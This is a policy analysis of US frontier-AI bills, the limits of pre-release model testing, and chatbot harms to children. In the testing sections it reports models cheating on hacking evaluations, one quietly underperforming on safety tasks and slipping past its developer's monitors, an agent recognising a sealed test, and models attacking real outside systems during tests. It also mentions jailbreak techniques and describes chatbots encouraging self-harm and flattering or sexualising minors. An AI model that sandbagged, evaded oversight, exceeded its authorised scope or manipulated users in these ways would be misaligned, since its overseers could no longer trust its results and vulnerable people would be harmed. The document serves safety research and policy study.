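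The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models. According to Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, the negotiators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays this account. The objection is consistent with the court requirement in the company's October draft.

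In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, but the department could not stop one that cooperated from releasing a model that did badly. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

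| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private verifiers that the government licenses | Private evaluators that register with the government | Still in dispute in September | The Energy Department |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government | Nobody, if the developer takes part in the testing |
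| When a court gets involved | After a final order, which may be 45 days into a suspension | Before any block | After the government's decision, if the developer sues | Only to enforce the duties |
| State AI laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar, and also stops states from suspending models on that ground | Overrides some; details unpublished | No general override |
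| Stage reached | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Never introduced | Never introduced | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |

### One uncertain model under two bills

Suppose a very large developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in three weeks. In tests, the model gave a trained biologist advice on making a virus spread more easily. Half the testers think the advice is dangerous new help. The others think the biologist could have found it in published papers, in which case it would not count as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act.

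| Stage | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer decides, and publishes its test results by release day | The developer decides |
| Warning | The verifier must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the risk is imminent | The evaluator must alert the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that finds an imminent risk |
| First restriction | The Secretary may impose one at once | A judge may impose one if the department asks |
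| Evidence needed | A preliminary determination that the risk is imminent | The department's own case, which the judge assesses afresh |
| Developer's reply | Ten days to request a hearing, then up to 30 days for the Secretary's decision | Arguments in court |
| Length | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods with written findings | As long as the court's order lasts |

Both bills require the evaluator to alert the government within 72 hours of reaching a firm conclusion. While its testers remain divided, the evaluator has no duty to report, and the developer can release the model on schedule. Neither bill guarantees that anyone outside the company will test a particular model before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could be released between the verifier's six-monthly reports. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment only after learning that there was something to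 assess.

If officials did learn of the disagreement, the bills would lead to different outcomes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the release based on the worried half's opinion, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk and sets no minimum probability. A judge reviewing a later final order would ask whether the Secretary had acted reasonably, which is fairly easy to show when half the experts agree. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge who owed it no deference and had to weigh the harm to users. The department would probably lose with the testers evenly split.

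The FRONTIER Act therefore works better than Anthropic's draft if the model is dangerous, but worse if it is harmless. The risk of irreversible harm is a strong reason to let officials act first, but 45 days is a long time to restrict a model without a judge's approval, more than twice as long as users waited for Fable 5. Congress could keep the Secretary's immediate power but require a judge to approve any restriction lasting longer than a week or two. That would limit the harm from a mistaken restriction without leaving a dangerous model on the market while a judge considers the case.

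### Evaluators chosen and paid by developers

Both bills let a developer choose its own verifier, and a verifier that depends on a few rich clients has a reason to please them. Bullock argued that Anthropic's unlicensed evaluators would end up selling "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The draft's ban on payment by result would not prevent this, because an evaluator paid a flat fee can still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

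The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensing to keep verifiers rigorous. King argues that verifiers will compete on their reputations and that the government can put a careless one out of business. He adds that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a preference for speed and low prices has nothing to do with finding problems, and a very thorough verifier may well be slow and expensive. Most of the pressure for rigour would have to come from the threat of losing the licence.

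The statutory rules on financial conflicts of interest are also oddly uneven. Auditors who only check whether a large developer followed its own framework can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't tie their pay to the result. The FRONTIER Act doesn't apply those rules directly to verifiers, who make the more important judgement. It leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write. Those regulations must cover verifiers' funding and independence, but they could be stricter or weaker than the rules for auditors.

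Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless deliberate misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small firms would risk the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity removes another reason to be careful. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by having the department assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would instead report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

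### A new office without a budget

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and which changes to a model require a new report, and to set up the systems for reporting incidents. The office would also read the companies' reports and advise the Secretary on emergencies. The bill authorises no money for any of this, and the fees it allows may cover only the cost of registering large developers.

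The June draft gave much of this work to CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, and authorised $100 million a year for it through fiscal year 2029, about ten times the centre's budget in May. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the centre.

King defends the scheme by arguing that it draws on private experts, so the government need not hire a large staff. The centre could still develop shared testing methods, and he separately wants Congress to invest heavily in it. The argument is sound for routine assessments, since developers would pay for them. It is weaker for licensing, because an official who can't evaluate a verifier's methods can't tell a good applicant from a bad one. It is weakest in an emergency, when the Secretary might have a few days to decide whether to stop a product with millions of users, relying mostly on information from a verifier that the developer chose.

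A slow office would also delay compulsory assessments. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department first licensed one with room for clients. If the rules took the full 180 days, the first assessments might not begin until at least 18 months after the bill became law. The Secretary's emergency power to suspend models has no such delay, so it could be used more than a year before verifiers began their work.

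### Capable models below the computing threshold

The bill's threshold may already be too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the computing power used to train them.

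If Kaplan's count includes the same stages of training as the bill's, some of the most capable models in the world would not be frontier models under the FRONTIER Act. Their developers would not have to publish reports on them, and the Secretary could not suspend them under the emergency power. The bill's limits on other government action would not protect them either, so officials could still use export controls, as they did in June. Anthropic would remain a covered company if it had trained any model above the threshold, but its safety framework would only have to cover its frontier models.

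The department could not fix this by itself, because the bill allows the Under Secretary to raise the threshold but not to lower it. The same clause requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of more efficient training. Those instructions conflict if efficient training makes smaller runs dangerous. The drafters seem to have assumed that a fixed threshold would gradually catch harmless models as computing kept getting cheaper, which may well happen too.

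The sponsors argue in the bill's defence that it should leave small companies alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying coverage to heavy research spending would spare start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape". However, the revenue and spending tests already exempt small companies from the costly duties, so a lower computing threshold would mostly require the smaller developers it covered to publish a report and report incidents.

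King supports the bill but wants the threshold to be able to move both up and down. He would also cover any model that scored high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities, however little computing it used. LawAI gave California similar advice about its frontier rules, recommending computing power as a first filter and tests of ability as a complement. Digital Applied's *Anthropic’s AI Policy Blueprint* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework used 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's figure. That would cover more of today's models, but developers could eventually get below it too.

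King found a similar gap in the size tests. A company counts as a very large developer only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, so it could spend well over $10 billion on research and avoid the strictest duties by selling very little. He would apply those duties to a company that met either test. The change would matter most for a lab that kept its strongest models for internal use.

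### Which state laws would give way

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say preemption would replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard. It is also a concession to members of Congress who, Cimino noted, are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit state regulation.

The bill would displace state requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. It would also stop states from requiring developers to have their handling of catastrophic risk certified or approved before releasing a model. States could still protect children, enforce civil rights and consumer laws, and regulate how hospitals or employers use AI. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

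The bill's wording leaves unclear whether it would preempt existing state laws. States could not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers, but the bill doesn't define "new". King takes the clause to cover new state laws. Hashim thinks it would also preempt California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If Hashim is right, there could be a gap in protection, because the bill doesn't delay preemption but gives large developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks.

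Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It also would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe enough, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time."

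The draft seems to conflict with Anthropic's position in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company as opposing preemption unless the federal law was "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". After the leak, Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause and make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and rules on a lab's ability to shut down a model.

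### What happens when this Congress ends

No federal law of this kind was in force in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and neither appears to have voted on it. The Senate negotiators had still not published their draft.

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, and could easily revise them to let the computing threshold move down and to give the new office a budget. Amodei expects the coming months to be an intense period for AI legislation and plans to lobby in person in Washington and in the states.

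## What tests before release can and cannot detect

The FRONTIER Act and competing proposals would work only if someone discovered in time to act that a model was dangerous. Testers can often show that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that it can't, or that its safeguards will hold once millions of people are using it.

### How testers examine a model

Testers first agree with the developer on what access they will have. They usually want several versions of the same model, some with the safeguards on and some with them off. SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risks, describes its access in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received one version of OpenAI's model with full public safeguards, one without the filters around the model, and one with no biological safeguards. It got access on October 26, sent its first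 findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

Some test tasks are exam questions, such as virology problems on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% and human experts 21.6%. Others require the model to act. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has models try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Unlike an exam, a range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, not just whether it knows the parts.

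Testers also try to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. They give it suitable tools, hours to work and repeated attempts. AISI reports that raising the usual limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A score therefore reflects what a model can do with a particular amount of computing power, and an attacker may have more.

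To test the safeguards, testers turn them on and try to get around them, for example by rewording a forbidden request or spreading it over a long conversation. They then read the records of what the model did, because a good score can be misleading. In a set of 40 hacking tasks, NIST identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had found the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The testers' report goes to the developer and sometimes to the public.

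### What AISI and CAISI have found

Results this year from the AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly models can improve on a hard test. Its cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that no model had completed it until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

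AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both got in on every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

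| Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
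| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A company that was monitoring its network might have caught the intrusion. Still, the models found routes that nobody had planned, and they built or repaired their own tools. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test seems to have measured a large jump in ability.

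Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less dramatic results from a different test, which used real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, Elite. It did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so human ideas of difficulty are an imperfect guide to its performance. A law barring models that could defeat the hardest available test would bar GPT-6 Astra if regulators used AISI's test, but not if they used Irregular's.

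Tests also go out of date quickly. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length doubled in less time than AISI needed to build the Zero Energy test. Two models have now solved it in every completed run, so it can show only whether the next model is faster or cheaper.

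CAISI, the American centre, has published several assessments of Chinese models. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports that CAISI put the model about that far behind the leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It published this assessment three weeks after GLM-5.2 became available for anyone to download.

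The timing was better for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI put the model online on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, so the two governments finished a first test while the developer could still have changed its plans, though they had no power to make it do so.

Testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never used one to take full control of the target, while the best models did so with 20 of the 41 on average. On The Last Ones, a test that simulates a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

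A model that succeeds only once in ten attempts could still be useful to a criminal. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 has about an 88% chance of getting in at least once. A small test can also miss a capability entirely. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about 25%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Whether a test has changed a release

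The best-documented change came from a private test. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the outer filters, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. The public safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so a tester with access only to the finished product would have missed the flaw. The fix added a second layer of protection in case someone defeated the filters, and nothing suggests that it changed the release date.

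The public record on government tests is much thinner. CAISI ran further tests during the limited preview of GPT-5.6, but officials had asked for the preview before those tests, and nobody has published a result that explains why they let it end. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later. Its Zero Energy results became public on December 1.

After the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release to see whether it would attack outside systems during a simulated hacking test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI published the finding on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI released the model.

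Governments may have influenced releases in private. AISI describes continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and a developer can fix a flaw without telling anyone. The public evidence supports the claim that tests can improve a model's safeguards before release, but it doesn't yet show that a government test result has kept a dangerous model off the market.

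### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because the model could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Hiding a test is difficult. In April AISI described putting an AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research.

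This problem affects some tests much more than others. A model can't fake a successful break-in, so Zero Energy is good evidence of ability whether or not the models recognised it as a test. A failure is more ambiguous, because the model might not have used its full ability. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This shows that a model can do less than its best without its developer noticing, though it doesn't prove that the model recognised a test.

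Tests of behaviour are the most vulnerable to error. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what these results show. AISI, however, found more unauthorised attacks than before in its own simulation. Both findings can be right, because AISI tested hacking exercises with protective filters turned off, whereas OpenAI looked at ordinary programming. A regulator who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression.

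Testers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, but realism can be dangerous. In July AISI gave AI agents open internet access during a hacking exercise. It later documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some were directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI attributes two of them to its model and notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. AISI ran its later test of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, with another AI model playing the outside world. This was safer, but a simulation may contain more clues that it isn't real.

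### Ability gained after release

A model can also become more dangerous after an accurate test. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen without anyone retraining the underlying model from scratch.

A small model can match a larger one, within limits, if users let it use more computing power on each task to work through many possible answers and combine the best. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text to reason. This weakens any rule that exempts smaller models, because an attacker can make up some of the difference by using more computing power.

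People can also build better systems around the model, by giving it tools, dividing a job among several copies or training it for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep agent combined a language model with a debugger and a code browser, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Once somebody publishes a good design, others can copy it for almost nothing.

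Finally, a government or criminal group may have something the testers lacked, such as secret data about software flaws or pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more computation in training would. Few people hold such data, so this concern is mainly about states.

Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in spreading responsibility beyond the companies that build models, but their conclusion is moderate. They want testing of models to continue and accept that the underlying model may remain the main limit on what anyone can do. They also suggest that testers would do better to ask what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time than how capable the model is in general. Officials could then see when attackers' resources had outgrown the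 test's assumption and would know to test again.

### What a short test misses

Some harms take longer to appear than any pre-release test lasts. SecureBio had 18 days between access and final report, and AISI spent four days testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither could have observed a person growing dependent on a chatbot over a year, or a firm gradually ceasing to train junior staff. Testers can simulate some long relationships, for instance by having software play a child, but they can't observe effects such as lost sleep or lost friendships in a simulated user.

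Safeguards can also fail after doing well in tests, as Fable 5's reportedly did, because attackers have more time than testers and learn from each other. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. In February AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

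### A single gate or continued monitoring

These limits have led many people to prefer continued monitoring to a single check before release. Under monitoring, the developer watches for misuse, reports incidents, periodically retests the model and strengthens its safeguards. The developer can then respond to a jailbreak that nobody anticipated at release. A government could require all this without controlling the release date.

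But monitoring also has serious gaps. It often detects harm only after it has begun, and it can involve reading people's private conversations. It also can't cover open-weight models once people have downloaded them, and those models' refusals may offer little protection. The Decoder reported that when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some reverse-engineering tasks, testers got past the refusal just by trying again.

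On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no rise in attacks yet comparable to the record rate of software fixes. Two months later, Britain's NCSC described "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to hosted ones. Developers could catch some of the resellers' customers by monitoring use, but they can't see what people do with downloaded models. An American check on new frontier models would have done little about these attacks, because the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities.

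The World Internet Conference recommends tests before release for irreversible harms, fast containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and long-term monitoring for harms that accumulate. The table applies this approach to the harms in this debate.

| Harm | Better suited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model that helps people make weapons | A gate | Nobody can withdraw the model or watch how people use it |
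| A hosted model at a new level of hacking skill | A gate, then monitoring | Defenders need a head start, and attackers will keep looking for jailbreaks |
| A new jailbreak of a hosted model | Monitoring | The developer can strengthen the safeguards within days or weeks |
| Dependence on chatbots, or lost jobs | Monitoring | The harm takes months or years to appear |
| A model that escapes control inside the company | A check before internal use, then monitoring | The danger exists before any public release |

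OpenAI already combines testing and monitoring when its own staff use a model. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, a model must pass an alignment test, which OpenAI calls "blocking", before employees can use it. OpenAI then monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning. The company can also act on a warning before testing is complete. When OpenAI could not rule out from early results that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, it expanded its tests of the model's safeguards and security.

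Review before release is therefore worth having for a short list of severe and irreversible harms, provided that officials don't treat a pass as permanent. They could require another test when a developer adds powerful tools, greatly increases the computing power available to users, or retrains the model. Repeating an existing test is cheap. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy at the median price would cost about $2,000 in model use, far less than the cost of building the network.

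### The record that would settle the question

Nobody can yet say how often tests before release correctly predict harm. To find out, testers would have to write down their predictions before release. For each model, they would record the exact version, the tools and computing power they allowed, what they found, how confident they were, and whether the developer changed anything as a result. After release, someone would log serious incidents and near misses, noting which model was involved and whether the attacker used an ability or a jailbreak that the testers had found.

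The case for review before release would be stronger if the models that worried testers later caused more serious incidents than other models, and in the ways the testers had predicted. If most incidents came from new tools, new jailbreaks or slow effects on users, money would be better spent on monitoring after release. Because catastrophes are rare, most of the evidence would have to come from near misses and repeat tests for many years.

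The benefits of a successful gate would also be hard to observe, because no one sees the harm that a withheld model would have done. Open-weight models can provide some evidence. If one reaches the level that made officials hold back an earlier model, and attackers then use it as the officials feared, the restriction probably provided a valuable delay. It probably prevented little if a year passes without such attacks.

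Britain publishes enough to begin such a record, but the United States does not, because CAISI has paused its public reports and the administration keeps its framework secret. When CAISI signed its testing agreements in May, Devin Lynch, a former official in the White House cyber office, wrote on LinkedIn that the centre needed to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with," according to Cybersecurity Dive. Without that information, even a long list of later incidents would not show whether CAISI's tests had worked.

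## Whether review would protect children

The Institute for Family Studies found that most Americans want AI tested for its effect on children and families, but the federal benchmark covers only hacking. A broader review would protect children only from dangers that testers can find before a product launches. Testers can find some dangers in an afternoon, but others appear only after months of use.

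### What families and state officials allege

*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) lists eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm or violence involving a teenager or young adult. Six concern ChatGPT and two Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Four are suicides, three of them by people under 18.

Juliana Peralta of Colorado died in November 2023, aged 13, after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots. Her family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbots manipulated her, encouraged her to withdraw from other people and held sexual conversations with her. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and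 told the court that it had directed him to help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be true, since months of messages can include both repeated referrals to help and passages that encourage self-harm.

Chat logs quoted in a lawsuit are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Many teenagers now use chatbots, so some who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on the suicide rate. Courts have had little chance to examine this question. The lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, was settled before it reached a jury.

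The evidence of sexual conversations comes mostly from parents. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent the main chatbot companies a letter with a sample of reports. In one, a chatbot playing a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In others, chatbots told children to hide a relationship from their parents. The letter does not estimate how common such conversations are.

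### Company data, surveys and experiments

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that roughly 560,000 weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures include adults, and they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help.

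About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots (those designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant), 24% at least weekly and 11% daily, according to figures from Minnesota's attorney general that the committee cites. The figures don't measure how many teenagers are dependent on the chatbots.

Experiments can show cause and effect, but the main ones have studied adults. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted it more, so companies have a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

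Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in 2025 with 981 adults. The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. A similar trial with 14-year-olds would be more useful but harder to justify ethically.

The evidence on AI-made abuse images is the most direct because no one disputes that AI made them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such material taken down, confirmed 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

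There is strong evidence that chatbots sometimes treat children dangerously, but only weak evidence on how often this leads to serious harm. This evidence is enough to justify testing, which is inexpensive, but the benefit of a ban is hard to estimate from it.

### Why a test of the model would miss most of this

A government test of an AI model would give the same result for two very different apps built on it. One might be a homework tutor that forgets each conversation and closes after an hour. The other might play a devoted boyfriend, remember everything a girl has told it and message her at midnight if she has been away.

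Most of the features that worry parents are part of the product built around the model: the character the chatbot plays, its memory, its notifications, the length of a session and the check on the user's age. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a limit on session length is a safety feature. Reviewers would have to examine the finished app with the settings a child would have.

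Testing the model would still help with flattery, which developers can produce by accident when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too eager to please. Some of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal pre-launch test for flattery. A review limited to new models would also have missed the problem, because it came in an update.

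Abuse images are the main exception, because offenders can run an open-weight image model on their own computers. Reviewers would have to act before the model's release, and could start by checking the training data. In 2023 researchers at Stanford confirmed that LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contained more than a thousand abuse images. Reviewers could also test the model's output, but a tester who makes an abuse image may have committed a crime. In November 2025 the British government said it would change the law to let authorised testers do this work.

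Hosted image tools are easier to check. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that about 23,000 of the images made in 11 days appeared to show children. A tester would probably have found the problem on the first day of testing before launch.

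### Researchers posing as teenagers

Outsiders have already tested finished chatbots by pretending to be children, usually without help from the company.

For *Fake Friend* (2025), CCDH's researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and wrote 60 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. That interface does not indicate to the model that the user is a child, so the 53% is a better measure of the model than of a teenager's account. CCDH's *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* (2026) traces many online harms to how companies design their products.

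ParentsTogether Action, another campaign group, tested Character.AI in 2025. Adults using accounts registered to children aged 13 to 17 spent 50 hours talking to 50 of its characters. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest group involved grooming or sexual exploitation. The researchers chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so an ordinary teenager might encounter harm much less often. But a product with good safeguards should not fail this often, even when testers are looking for harmful responses.

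In a more controlled academic study, published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) gave 25 chatbots the same three scripts, in which a teenager described suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault or drug use. General assistants responded appropriately 83% of the time and companion chatbots 22%. The researchers ran each script only once per chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about any single product. But the gap between the two types is too large to be chance, and it supports the case for testing products as well as models.

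These audits show that testing before launch is feasible. A regulator could keep a secret set of scripts, run each one many times on a child's account and publish the failure rate. The regulator should also score how well the chatbot helps. Otherwise a company could pass by making its chatbot end the conversation whenever a child mentions suicide, which might leave that child with nobody to talk to. The regulator would also need longer simulated conversations.

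### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

California has come closest to requiring checks on children's chatbots before launch. Its first attempt, AB 1064, was mainly a ban. The version that reached the governor in 2025, after amendments removed several provisions, would have kept children from using any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations (California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025)). In effect, a company would have had to test its chatbot to know whether children could use it.

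Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying it could unintentionally ban minors from using such products at all. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that educational tools would still have been allowed. Newsom's worry was reasonable given the bill's wording, because almost any general chatbot can give a harmful answer if someone tries hard enough, and the bill did not say how rare such answers had to be.

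Early in 2026 the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, worked with OpenAI on a ballot measure. They dropped it after child safety groups objected to its loopholes and to a company helping to write its own rules. Legislators used the measure's framework for SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

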